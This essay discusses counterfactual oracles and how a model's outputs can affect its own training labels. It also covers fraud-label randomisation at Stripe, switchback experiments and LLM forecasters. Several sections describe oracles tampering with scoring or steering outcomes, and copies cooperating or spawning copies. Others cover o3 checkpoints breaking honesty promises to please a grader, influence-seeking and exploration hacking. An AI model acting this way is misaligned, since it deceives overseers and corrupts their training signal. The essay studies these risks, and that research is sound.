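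Gradient descent can still reward a computation for its later effects if the gradient has a path back from those effects. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) describes such a path in language models, which predict text one piece at a time. The gradient from a later piece runs back into the model's computation at earlier pieces, so training may sacrifice some accuracy now to prepare for what comes next. In informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, blocking this path hurt the smallest models' performance little and larger models' more, though the essay gives no figures. Even with the path open, the model has no incentive to make the text itself easier to predict, because the training text already exists. An oracle's influence on later episodes runs through investors and customers, and the gradient has no path back through them.

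### Why a model might care about later episodes anyway

A model could seek influence on later episodes even if training never rewarded it. In his reply to Dai, Evan Hubinger (evhub) called seeking such influence "non-myopia" and separated two causes. With something like population-based training, the objective itself rewards performance across episodes. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the training rewards the wrong thing. With ordinary training, the objective may be right while the resulting model pursues something else, which is a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger found the second case quite plausible, because models that care about the future may be simpler or easier for training to find.

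Dai first took this to mean that training could get stuck at a far-sighted model because every small change would make its current performance worse. He later thought this unlikely, because some of the parameters probably control how far ahead the model plans. If planning ahead raises the failure rate from 20% to 22%, gradient descent should gradually shorten the planning horizon until the model ignores later episodes.

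Hubinger's answer drew on reinforcement learning, where a discount factor reduces the weight of delayed rewards. With a factor of 0.9 and episodes of ten steps, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value. A reward eleven steps away falls in the next episode, so training gives it no weight. A model that had learned the simpler rule of multiplying by 0.9 at every step would give it 31%. Hubinger expected models to value rewards in the next episode in this way if their actions could affect it.

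Dai replied that a counterfactual oracle gives one answer and gets one score, so it needs no discount factor. He said designers could set the factor to zero in other cases too. But he added that inner alignment can fail in so many ways that looking for a general solution is probably better than blocking this one failure.

They did not settle whether training would ever detect a far-sighted model. Dai's argument works only when far-sightedness worsens the model's performance in training. *IID vs Myopia* distinguishes a world whose episodes are independent from a learner that ignores later episodes, two ideas its author had earlier conflated. When episodes are independent, strategies that span several of them bring no benefit, so a model has no need to learn them and a far-sighted model has no reason to use them. In the simulated economy of 26 companies, a far-sighted oracle and a myopic one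 would give the same forecasts, and training could not distinguish between them.

If the owner then moved the far-sighted oracle to a company with a persistent state, it might start to slant its forecasts. Training would now discourage this, but slowly, because only the few hidden answers produce a gradient. A capable model could also forecast honestly until a single slanted answer would have a large and lasting effect, and the random draw would hide that answer only with probability ε.

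The argument from simplicity is also disputed. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor's picture of the world might include a system that makes predictions without identifying that system as the predictor itself. Hubinger replied that the predictor would then store the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its picture of the world. He expected the two to merge because training favours simpler models. Maxwell countered that having a brain doesn't give people an understanding of how brains work, and he and Hubinger did not reach agreement.

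Redwood Research argues that simplicity might favour the short-sighted model, because a model that seeks reward now for the sake of a long-term goal needs extra reasoning to notice when reward no longer serves that goal. That reasoning may weaken or never develop if training never exercises it.

### The label is part of the world

Alex Turner disputed an earlier step in the argument, Dai's claim that secure automatic scoring rules out reward hacking. Turner objected that the scoring system and whatever produces the label are both physical objects, and that nothing makes either of them causally independent of the oracle. He argued that making them hard to hack is no better than relying on confinement, since "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

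Dai asked whether the precautions at least made the risk much smaller. Christiano replied that gradient descent won't optimise for hacking the scoring system, so the worry is about inner alignment.

With squared error, the size of an update is proportional to the gap between label and answer, so if the oracle made the system record a gap of zero, there would be no update. Training would neither strengthen nor remove the tampering, and the parameters responsible would persist, as successful ones do under Ofer's method. Christiano accepted that such an oracle would stop changing. He pointed out that the same is true of a model that interferes with its training in any other way, or copies itself to another computer.

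Dai then worked out which goal the model would need to have.

| What the model tries to minimise | What it might do if it could escape confinement |
|---|---|
| The loss that the scoring system records | Alter the record |
| The real distance between its answer and the outcome | Change the outcome to match its answer |
| The same distance, treating the outcome as beyond its influence | Neither |

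Dai first thought a model that minimises the real distance would be enough, but then noticed that it would still have a motive to break out and make the company's profit match its forecast. The designers need a model that ignores its influence on the label even when it has some. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted whether training could be made to converge on it. Without tampering, models with any of these goals could give the same answers and get the same scores, so collecting more labels won't distinguish them.

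The goal may be less unnatural than it sounded to Dai. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls it consequence-blindness and compares it to the aim of counterfactual oracles. In theory, language models trained on human text already have this training goal, since no prediction can change text that people have already written. But the essay warns that this becomes less true as models' own output enters their training data, and that a model need not adopt the goal it is trained on. An oracle that learns online has the first problem from the start.

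### Cooperating with later copies

An oracle that maximizes only its score in the current episode might still give answers that help its later copies. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 now and a reward of −10 in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose the agent expects its counterparts in other episodes to reason exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so its total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so its total is 0. Refraining therefore looks better, even though the agent gives no weight to its successor's reward. This reasoning is called superrationality.

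The erasure test proposed in the previous section gives an oracle the same choice, since raising the second prediction adds 0.25 to its loss if the prediction is hidden and makes the next round quiet if it is published. An oracle that takes earlier predictions as given considers only the added loss. If an oracle instead treats its own choice as evidence of what its earlier copies chose, it expects a loss of 1.35 if it raises the prediction and 2 if it doesn't, so it raises the prediction.

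Uncertainty about the time step can have a similar effect. In another version of the example, pressing the button takes 10 reward from every agent after the thousandth time step. An agent that doesn't know its time step will refrain if it thinks the chance that it is past the thousandth is above 10%, because the expected loss then exceeds the reward of 1 for pressing.

In a comment on Dai's post, Ofer suggested that an oracle might cause many copies of itself to run in conditions where they are almost certain to get a perfect score, for instance with the right answer already stored inside them. If there were 99 such copies and one original, and the oracle could not tell which it was, it might put its own chance of a perfect score at 99% or more. It would have the copies run purely to do well in the current episode. Christiano replied that episodic training would penalise the behaviour if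 it appeared during training, and Ofer agreed to class it as an inner alignment problem.

Gradient descent also discourages superrational cooperation, because a hidden prediction above 0.5 scores worse than a prediction of 0 in the same history, whatever the earlier copies did. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expected policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probability of individual actions, to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such dilemmas if they had trained on similar ones. The commenter thought that selection among whole policies might instead teach them to collude. Krueger and colleagues' results fit both expectations.

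*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building the refusal to cooperate into the agent by giving it a "dumb decision theory". Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, largely meets this requirement, because today's answer cannot cause yesterday's. However, agents that cooperate with their copies often do better, so a causal agent that could rewrite itself would have a reason to start cooperating.

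### Evidence from language models

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly some language models pursue reward, but mainly the reward for the task at hand. A model that pursues a good grade and one that pursues what its developers want behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The paper separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

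Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The more the copies differ in behaviour, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and respond to that instead.

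They applied the method to an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Each percentage below comes from about 300 samples.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader is said to reward completion | Promises broken if the grader is said to reward honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
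| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also increasingly sided with the grader on style, such as the use of double quotation marks. When the documents described disagreements between other authorities, the checkpoints' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. In a separate comparison, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

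This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care about its grade, but not that the model cares about later episodes. A counterfactual oracle that wants only a high score on the current question has a reason to forecast honestly, because its answer is scored only when nobody reads it, though Turner's worry about tampering would remain. Redwood Research contrasts such models with "influence-seekers", which will give up reward now if that helps them remain in use. Unlike influence-seekers, the policies selected by Ofer's method happen to last rather than trying to.

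Højmark and colleagues use a definition that covers both a model that values the grade for itself and one that wants it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later, so they cannot tell these motives apart. Redwood Research suggests an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated system. A model that cares only about the current reward should set that reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker might not, for fear that the developers wouldn't deploy it. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer. Training against bad results may also produce influence-seekers that are harder to notice.

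*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that models fine-tuned to influence the outcome of their own later training could do so, and that frontier models sometimes reason about doing so when they have enough information about their training. The first finding is about ability, since the researchers trained the models to behave this way. The second is closer to a spontaneous tendency, but it does not establish that the models would act on their reasoning.

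*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list published in July 2026 to accompany a paper by Højmark and colleagues, still includes the open question of whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. According to the list, the case that it does is strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later.

Researchers could adapt the method of invented documents to an oracle. One copy would read that its published forecasts make later questions easier to answer, and the other would read that they have no such effect. If only the first copy slanted its forecasts, lowering its current score, its belief about later episodes would be the cause. Researchers still could not tell whether the model was planning for those episodes or cooperating with its copies.

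## Payment companies that randomise some decisions to obtain labels

Companies that process card payments train models to block the ones that look fraudulent. Nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so some companies let through a small random share of the payments they would otherwise block and use the results as labels. As with erasure, a random draw cancels the effect of the model's output in a few cases, and the model is trained on those.

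### Letting suspicious payments through

Stripe adopted such a scheme after one of its models got worse. Michael Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes this with illustrative dates and thresholds. The model predicts whether a payment will lead to a chargeback for fraud, in which the cardholder disputes the payment and the business has to return the money. It gives each payment a score, and Stripe blocks any that score above 50.

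A year after launching the first model, the engineers trained a new one in the same way on newer data, and it did much worse in both testing and use. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the payments it blocked had no outcomes and were missing from the new training data. Manapat accepted the common explanation that fraudsters adapt, but didn't think it accounted for such a large drop. The abstract of an earlier talk by Manapat with the same title adds that a new model trained without the blocked payments will be biased towards the kinds of fraud that the old one missed.

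A company could instead record every blocked payment as fraud, but then each false alarm adds a false label to the next model's training data. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) tested how this affects two age groups. The gap between their false alarm rates tended to widen as the false labels accumulated, even after a correction meant to make the model fairer.

Stripe let through a random 5% of the payments that scored above 50. Suppose the model marks 1,000 payments for blocking, 50 of them are let through, and 20 of those prove fraudulent. Each payment had a 1 in 20 chance of getting through, so each one that did counts 20 times. The estimated number of frauds among the 1,000 is therefore 20 × 20 = 400. The other 30 were legitimate, so the model wrongly marked an estimated 30 × 20 = 600 payments, or 60% of the total.

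This method is called inverse-probability weighting. If a payment gets through with probability p, its outcome has weight 1/p when we see it and zero otherwise, so its average weight is p × (1/p) = 1. This makes the estimate unbiased, but it is still noisy. If there are really 400 frauds and each independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the estimated number of frauds has a standard deviation of about 87. Dividing an oracle's erased losses by ε applies the same weighting.

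Manapat uses the weights to estimate how much fraud the model catches. In his example, 900,000 of a million payments score below 50, and 10,000 of these prove fraudulent. Stripe lets through 5,000 of the 100,000 that score above 50, and 4,000 of these prove fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 gets a weight of 20 and each payment that scored below 50 gets a weight of 1, so the 4,000 frauds represent 80,000, and the model catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The next model is trained with the same weights.

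A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through costs money and provides little information. Manapat therefore recommends letting through more payments with scores just above 50 and very few with scores near 100, perhaps one in 10,000. But a payment let through at that rate counts 10,000 times in estimates of the model's accuracy, so Stripe's estimates for the previous 90 days jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period.

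Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), drawing on experience at Booking.com, write in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that companies commonly use a control group of payments that they always approve. They add that this is expensive because the company knowingly lets some fraud through. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Leela Senthil Nathan, another Stripe engineer, also lists counterfactual evaluation among the main problems in building the company's fraud system.

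It isn't clear whether Stripe still does this. A later article by one of its engineers, *How we built it*, doesn't mention letting payments through at random. The article reports that the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Calculating that rate requires an estimate of how blocked payments would have turned out, but the article doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

Other recent work lacks such labels. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a fraud detector on 16,140 real payments, including 813 frauds, all of which an earlier system had allowed, so the results don't show how the detector would perform on payments that system blocked. In insurance, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, giving those that look more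 suspicious a higher chance of selection.

### How earlier decisions reach the labels

Manapat wanted to know which payments Stripe would see "in the absence of any blocking at all". This corresponds to the no-answers target, but letting individual payments through at random gives only the single-erasure target. The difference matters when one block leads to another attempt.

Suppose a thief wants to buy one television with a stolen card and will try up to ten times. The model marks every attempt for blocking, but each has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The thief succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The estimate counts a success 20 times, so it averages about 8 frauds. This matches the average number of attempts the thief makes when the model is in use. Without the model, the first attempt would have succeeded and there would have been one fraud.

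Manapat noticed that repeated attempts break the method, because it assumes that payments are independent. He fixes this by making one draw for the whole checkout session, much like erasing an oracle's answers in groups. The thief then gets the television 5% of the time, and each such fraud counts 20 times, so the average count is one fraud. This also makes theft harder, since the thief no longer gets ten chances. But it doesn't remove the influence of payments blocked in earlier sessions, which can also change the model's inputs. One input Manapat mentions is the number of payments declined on the card in the past day.

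Fraudsters may also change their methods over months. Tax and colleagues write that a blocked fraudster is likely to modify the attack until it works, and that fraudsters sometimes retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them. A random sample of today's marked payments can't include attacks that fraudsters have abandoned. *How we built it* reports that fraud shifted from mainly stolen-card fraud towards a mix that includes rapid card testing, but doesn't say whether blocking caused this. None of these sources measures how much blocking changes later fraud, and Tax and colleagues say there is "limited insight" into how fraudsters respond.

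Chargebacks arrive late. Manapat says that a cardholder may take a week or two months to dispute a payment, so Stripe left a gap of 60 days between its newest training data and the present. When an oracle forecasts profits, such a delay lets later forecasts change the outcome. Blocking a later payment can't change whether a thief made an earlier one, though it might change whether the cardholder notices and disputes it. None of these sources measures that effect, but they do describe the problem of labels being old when they arrive. Tax and colleagues point out that a company may then be unable to detect a change in fraud, let alone adapt to it, unless the payments themselves also look different.

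Several systems can also act on the same payment. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that the bank that issued a card can decline a payment separately from Stripe's assessment, so the bank may still stop a suspicious payment that Stripe lets through. Stripe's draw therefore shows what happens when Stripe doesn't apply its own model's decision but the banks still apply theirs, just as hiding one oracle's forecast leaves its competitors' forecasts public. Tax and colleagues describe a similar effect inside one company, where updating a model that checks logins changes which fraudsters reach the model that checks payments. They don't report how large the effect is, and none of these sources describes a draw shared between companies.

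### A better model that produced worse training data

Adyen, another payment company, did measure one way in which a model's decisions affect the next model. *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2024) studies a system that tries to get more payments authorised, rather than to block fraud. For each payment, the system chooses among several interventions that might help get it authorised, and the label is whether the payment was authorised.

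Adyen's older method usually chose the intervention with the highest predicted chance of success and otherwise chose at random, 1%, 4% or 6% of the time. The new method, SquareCB, gives each alternative the probability

1 / (A + γ × gap),

where A is the number of interventions, the gap is how far the alternative's predicted success falls below the best one's, and γ sets how strongly the gap counts. With two interventions, predicted success rates of 95% and 90%, and γ = 1,000, the weaker one has a probability of 1/52, or about 2%. The system therefore rarely tries interventions that it expects to fail.

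In a four-week test on live payments, the best version of SquareCB improved results by 0.1%. But the data it produced had about half the share of failures to learn from, because the share of successes rose from 87.4% to 93.5%. When Vangara and Egg trained a new model on these data, it did 0.2% worse than one trained on data from the older method.

They suspect that this could lead to a cycle. Adyen retrains on a moving window of recent data, so old failures drop out of the training set. A weaker model would then make more varied choices and produce more failures, which would improve the next model. They call this the "Goldfish Effect", but their results show only the first step, in which a better policy leads to a worse model.

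The decisions affected the next model by changing which interventions had labels. The results don't suggest that the decisions also changed how banks or customers behaved later, but the paper doesn't test for this. More random choices would therefore help here, unlike at the company where earlier forecasts had changed profits. Weighting might help too, since SquareCB's probabilities are known, but Vangara and Egg leave that to future work.

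### Measuring what carries over

Companies in other industries have tried to measure how long the effects of a decision last. Suppose a ride-hailing company wants to test a higher fare. If it charges half the riders more, some of them may leave, which frees drivers for the other half. The first group's fare then affects the second group's experience. In a switchback experiment, the company instead switches the whole market between the old fare and the new one, choosing at random for each block of time. *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash* (Kastelman and Ramesh, 2018) describes how the delivery company uses such tests region by region.

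The remaining difficulty is carry-over, where one block's treatment affects outcomes in the next. For example, a higher fare may put riders off at once and attract more drivers later. Suppose it lowers the share of people who request a ride by 2 percentage points for the first 30 minutes and raises it by 1 point after that, and that the effect ends as soon as the old fare returns. If the company alternates fares every hour, the new fare appears to lower the share by half a point. If it kept the new fare permanently, the share would rise by 1 point.

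More data would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) found that, in simulations with strong carry-over, methods that gave more precise estimates were also more likely to find a significant effect in the wrong direction.

One remedy is to discard data from the start of each block, called the burn-in. In the example, discarding the first 30 minutes gives the correct answer of 1 point. Another remedy is a washout period, a gap between treatments long enough for the effects of the last one to fade. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) warns that a washout may fail if the treatment has lastingly changed people's behaviour, as with the depositors who moved their money after the gloomy forecast.

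Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, measured carry-over in real data from a ride-sharing platform. They used 149 two-week experiments across 114 markets, for a total of 890 combinations of experiment and market. Each market switched between treatments every 56 minutes. For each combination, they compared treated and untreated intervals minute by minute after a switch and fitted a smooth curve to the differences. In 68% of the curves, the estimated effect changed sign as the treatment went on.

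That figure probably overstates how often the true effect reverses, because the minute-by-minute estimates were noisy and a curve for a treatment with almost no effect can easily cross zero by chance. The finding still held when Xiong and colleagues fitted curves over 112 minutes.

They then added effects with these shapes to historical data and compared ways of scheduling the switches. The best schedule used random intervals that were, on average, about twice as long as those in the platform's usual schedule, and its mean squared error was 33% lower. Across all the schedules, balancing treatments between times of day and days of the week mattered most, because it reduces noise, and the average interval length mattered less. The platform's usual schedule already balanced treatments this way.

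Experimenters still have to decide how much of each block to discard. According to *Carryover detection in switchback experimentation*, a 2025 workshop paper, they often guess from intuition. Liu and Zhong (2026) present a test in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* and try it in simulations. They check whether treatments more than m periods ago still affect the outcome, starting with a small m and increasing it until they no longer detect an effect. This gives a lower bound on how long carry-over lasts, so the test can show that a washout is too short but not that it is long enough.

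An oracle's owner could run a switchback by alternating between periods with published forecasts and periods of silence. A ride-sharing market can switch about 360 times in two weeks, but if a company needs six quarters of silence for most of the effects to fade, 360 blocks of that length would take 540 years. The owner would need many similar companies instead, and forecasts for one might affect the others. Even then, any lasting effects of forecasts published before the experiment would be present in both kinds of period, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal them.

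### Missing outcomes and altered outcomes

A blocked payment has no outcome, so Stripe randomly allows some payments it would otherwise block, which creates labels that would not exist without the randomisation. When an oracle's forecast of a company's profit is published, the company still reports a profit, but the forecast may have changed it. Random erasure selects the labels that the oracle's current answer has not affected.

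The oracle therefore gets far fewer labels. In Manapat's example, Stripe can learn from 905,000 of a million payments, because it also sees the outcome of every payment that scored below 50. An oracle with ε = 5% would learn from 50,000 of a million questions. Its owner will also be tempted to use the other 950,000 outcomes, which can be observed anyway and look like ordinary labels. Training on them would push the oracle towards self-confirming forecasts.

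An oracle can also make its own predictions come true more easily than a fraud model can. A gloomy forecast can bankrupt a company, but a high fraud score can't turn an honest payment into a fraudulent one. Stripe's experience shows that a business can train a model on labels collected through random draws. It doesn't show whether such draws stop a model from learning to manipulate outcomes, because a fraud model has little opportunity to do so within a single payment.

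This difference also limits how much of Stripe's method an oracle's owner can copy. Stripe varies the chance of a let-through with the model's score. Suppose an owner erased 20% of gloomy forecasts and 1% of cheerful ones. Without weights, the oracle would gain from giving answers that are rarely scored, because an unscored answer gets zero, which is the highest reward possible under negative squared error. Dividing each score by its probability of erasure would fix that. But if half of all forecasts are gloomy and investors know the rule, they can infer that a missing forecast has a 95% chance of being gloomy. They may then sell their shares as if they had read it, and the label would no longer show what happens when investors know nothing about the forecast. The owner can avoid this by making the chance of erasure depend only on the question, not on the answer.

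## Language models trained on forecasting questions that have resolved

Stripe has to let some fraud through to obtain its labels. Developers of AI forecasters can avoid this kind of loss by asking about events that have already happened. A language model's training text ends at a certain date, so the model has no information about later events. Developers can ask it about one of those events, show it only news from before the supposed date of the forecast, and immediately score its answer against the known outcome. The event happened before the model answered, so the answer can't have influenced it.

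### Questions from betting markets and from the news

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability, and its reward was the negative of Brier's penalty.

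The model was trained on the questions in chronological order, using each only once because repeating them led it to memorise the outcomes. A larger run added 100,000 computer-generated questions. The test used 1,265 later questions. A forecaster who always says 50% would have a penalty of 0.25 on them.

| Forecaster | Mean Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
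| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, combining seven answers | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

(Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies.)

The market was clearly more accurate than the model, but the model's forecasts contained information that the prices didn't reflect. In a simulation that bought one share per question, trading on these forecasts made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, mostly on questions where the market was close to 50%. The simulation allowed a cent per share for fees and price changes, but its bets could not affect the real market or the events.

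On a yes-or-no question, bad reasoning often earns a good reward by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore made open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine, from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, and another discarded unclear ones and removed hints. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, and leaving these leaks in the training data made the forecaster worse. About 52,000 of 745,000 questions remained after filtering.

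Their forecaster, which has 8 billion parameters, names an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. With F = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

F + 2qF − q².

This is Armstrong and O'Rourke's method for constructing scores, with g(q) = q + q², so an honest answer with a chance p of being right scores p + p² on average. Without the first F, it would score only p², which is 0.0025 for a guess with a 5% chance. A model trained without the first F answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. With the first F, the same guess scores 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

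This reward suits past questions because nobody can change their outcomes. If people read the answers and acted on them, a model could earn the maximum reward of 2 by predicting an outcome with certainty and so causing it.

On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI that is about 15 times as large. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) note that nobody has yet tested the trained model with real money or in expert tournaments.

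The training procedure can distort a proper scoring rule. Many of these projects use GRPO, which draws several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The standard version also divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that this division can change the probability that training aims for. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the model's answers cluster around 20%. Their rewards differ about four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, so the division shrinks the corrections more when it happens. By their formula, training then aims for about 6%. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, 39% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with standard GRPO, compared with 8% without the division.

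### Why past questions resemble complete erasure

If nobody used a model before the events in its training data resolved, training on those events is like erasing every answer it could have given. The labels match the no-answers target for that period. Random erasure couldn't achieve this for a company that earlier forecasts had changed. Even population-based training can't reward a candidate for making such events more predictable, because no candidate affected them.

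However, the training doesn't teach a model to ignore influence it gains later, so models trained on historical data still carry the risk that *Joint Scoring Rules* describes.

The comparison with erasure also depends on when the events happened. Chandak and colleagues used events up to April 2025, the month their base model came out. Ye and colleagues started from a model that had been public since 28 July 2025 and used forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. This ensured that the model had not memorised the outcomes, but people could already use it while the events were unfolding. Its effect on the events was probably tiny. Older events would avoid this problem, but Xu and colleagues warn that resolved questions may appear in the text a model first learned from. Only events that happened after that text ends and before the model's release avoid both problems.

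Ye and colleagues scored forecasts from several dates against the same outcome, and got 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 past events. Doing this with an oracle in public use would bias the labels, because people who read a later forecast could change the outcome that an earlier one is scored against. Nobody read the forecasts in this study, so they couldn't affect the outcomes. On the main test, the Brier penalty (here on a scale from 0 to 2) fell from 0.731 before training to 0.668 with one date per event and 0.626 with several.

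Past outcomes still reflect what other forecasters published. A government may have acted on a warning from its own economists, and traders may have acted on Polymarket's prices. The labels are therefore free of this model's influence, but not of the influence of other forecasts.

The data also go out of date. Chandak and colleagues point out that a fixed set of questions loses value when developers move to newer base models, whose training data may already include the answers. Questions that resolved before a model's release also can't show how people respond to its forecasts, such as whether depositors move their money when a forecast is gloomy.

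Resolved questions are also not a random sample. "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve as yes in March but as no only in December, so in June every resolved question of this kind has the answer yes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by using only questions that were due to close before they assembled the data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that yes-or-no questions written from news articles over-represent things that happened. Random erasure has neither problem, because the draw doesn't depend on the outcome.

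### Training on new questions every day

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that waits for events to happen, though Chandak and colleagues consider waiting too slow. At 8 pm each day, it gives a model 500 questions about the next day. The model searches the web and gives probabilities, which the system stores. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates negative Brier rewards and updates the model. Over eight days, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

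On average, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because their outcomes were not available in time. This can bias the labels even if nobody reads the forecasts. Suppose half of all events happen, and the system finds 90% of the yes answers in time but only 40% of the no answers. It then discards 35% of the questions, and 69% of the remaining labels are yes.

The paper doesn't describe anyone acting on the forecasts before the outcomes were known, so the experiment resembles an oracle with every answer hidden. If a company sold the forecasts and trained on the same questions, customers who acted on the forecasts could change the outcomes, and therefore the training labels. FutureWorld includes a question about the highest temperature in Dallas, which no customer can change. It also includes one about which words Google will use on its next earnings call, and the speakers could respond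 to a published forecast.

The size of the effect depends on how many people follow the same model. The company from the ten daily forecasts, for example, earns 10 + s(0.6x − 3) million dollars if a share s of its audience reads a forecast of x million. A model that keeps training on the published profits would settle as follows.

| Share of the audience that follows the model | Settled forecast (millions) |
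|---|---|
| 1% | 10.03 |
| 10% | 10.3 |
| 50% | 12.1 |
| 100% | 17.5 |

Copies of one model also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten different forecasters each have a tenth of the audience and typically miss by 1 million, and their errors are independent. Their average typically misses by about 0.3 million, which moves the profit by about 0.2 million. Ten copies that give the same answer would move it by 0.6 million.

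If the company hid a forecast from one customer, the others could still read it, so a single random draw per question would have to decide whether to hide the forecast from all customers. This wouldn't hide forecasts made by copies of the model on other people's computers, and Chandak and colleagues have released their model for anyone to run.

Whether this training would reward influence depends on which answers people read. If people read an answer that never enters training, the update treats the outcome as fixed. If they read one of the answers in a GRPO group, the update may credit that answer with an outcome it helped to cause. Suppose a group contains the answers 10% and 50%, and the event's probability becomes whichever answer people read. If each answer were published and then scored on the resulting outcome, the expected penalties would be 0.09 and 0.25, and training would favour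 10% because it makes the event more predictable.

GRPO scores both answers against the same outcome. If people are equally likely to read either, both have an expected penalty of 0.25, so neither has an advantage. If people read the 10% forecast nine times in ten, its expected penalty falls to about 0.12 while the other's stays at 0.25. Training would then reinforce the forecast people already read more often, whether or not it was the more predictable one.

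### AI forecasters in tournaments and markets

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and might stay ahead until mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were level with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, on its own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

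Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, cautions that tournament results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Those results are also weak evidence for training on resolved questions. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic writes that the most successful approach so far has combined an ordinary language model with software that gathers relevant information, and that, as far as it knows, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast.

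People trade on the forecasts. Hindustan Times reported that the company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on an initial $100,000 at Kalshi, a prediction market, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays one founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%, but acknowledges that this could be luck. The most successful traders are the most likely to attract attention, so these figures don't show what a typical AI forecaster earns.

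A forecast can also spread through trading. FutureWorld lets its models read prediction markets, so one AI's bet can change the price that another AI uses as evidence. If an owner bet on a forecast and then hid it from customers, other people and models could still learn something about it from the price.

### Whether outcomes respond

Large purchases of a share change its price, whereas a bet on the weather doesn't change the weather. Legal scholars of capital markets illustrate this influence with the investor Warren Buffett. If he buys shares at $30 and his purchase raises the price to $33, other investors take this as a sign that the company is good and buy too, so the price rises further. His forecast comes true at first, though the price will fall again if the company's profits disappoint.

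His warnings could have the opposite effect. Suppose he avoids private equity, which invests in companies that are not publicly traded, and other investors withdraw their money. The remaining funds can then afford only their best prospects, which raises average returns and makes his warning look mistaken. For example, if ten possible investments would return 20%, 18%, 16% and so on down to 2%, investing equally in all of them returns 11%, while investing equally in the best five returns 16%.

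On this argument, markets react to a forecaster with a long record and many followers, especially one who invests in line with the forecasts, but rarely to an ordinary investment manager. Some AI forecasters now have good records and money at stake, but they have had only a few months of success, compared with Buffett's decades. The argument is theoretical and hard to test because so many other things affect returns. It also implies that we can properly test a forecaster only if people don't know the forecast or the event can't respond to it, which is close to the idea behind counterfactual oracles.

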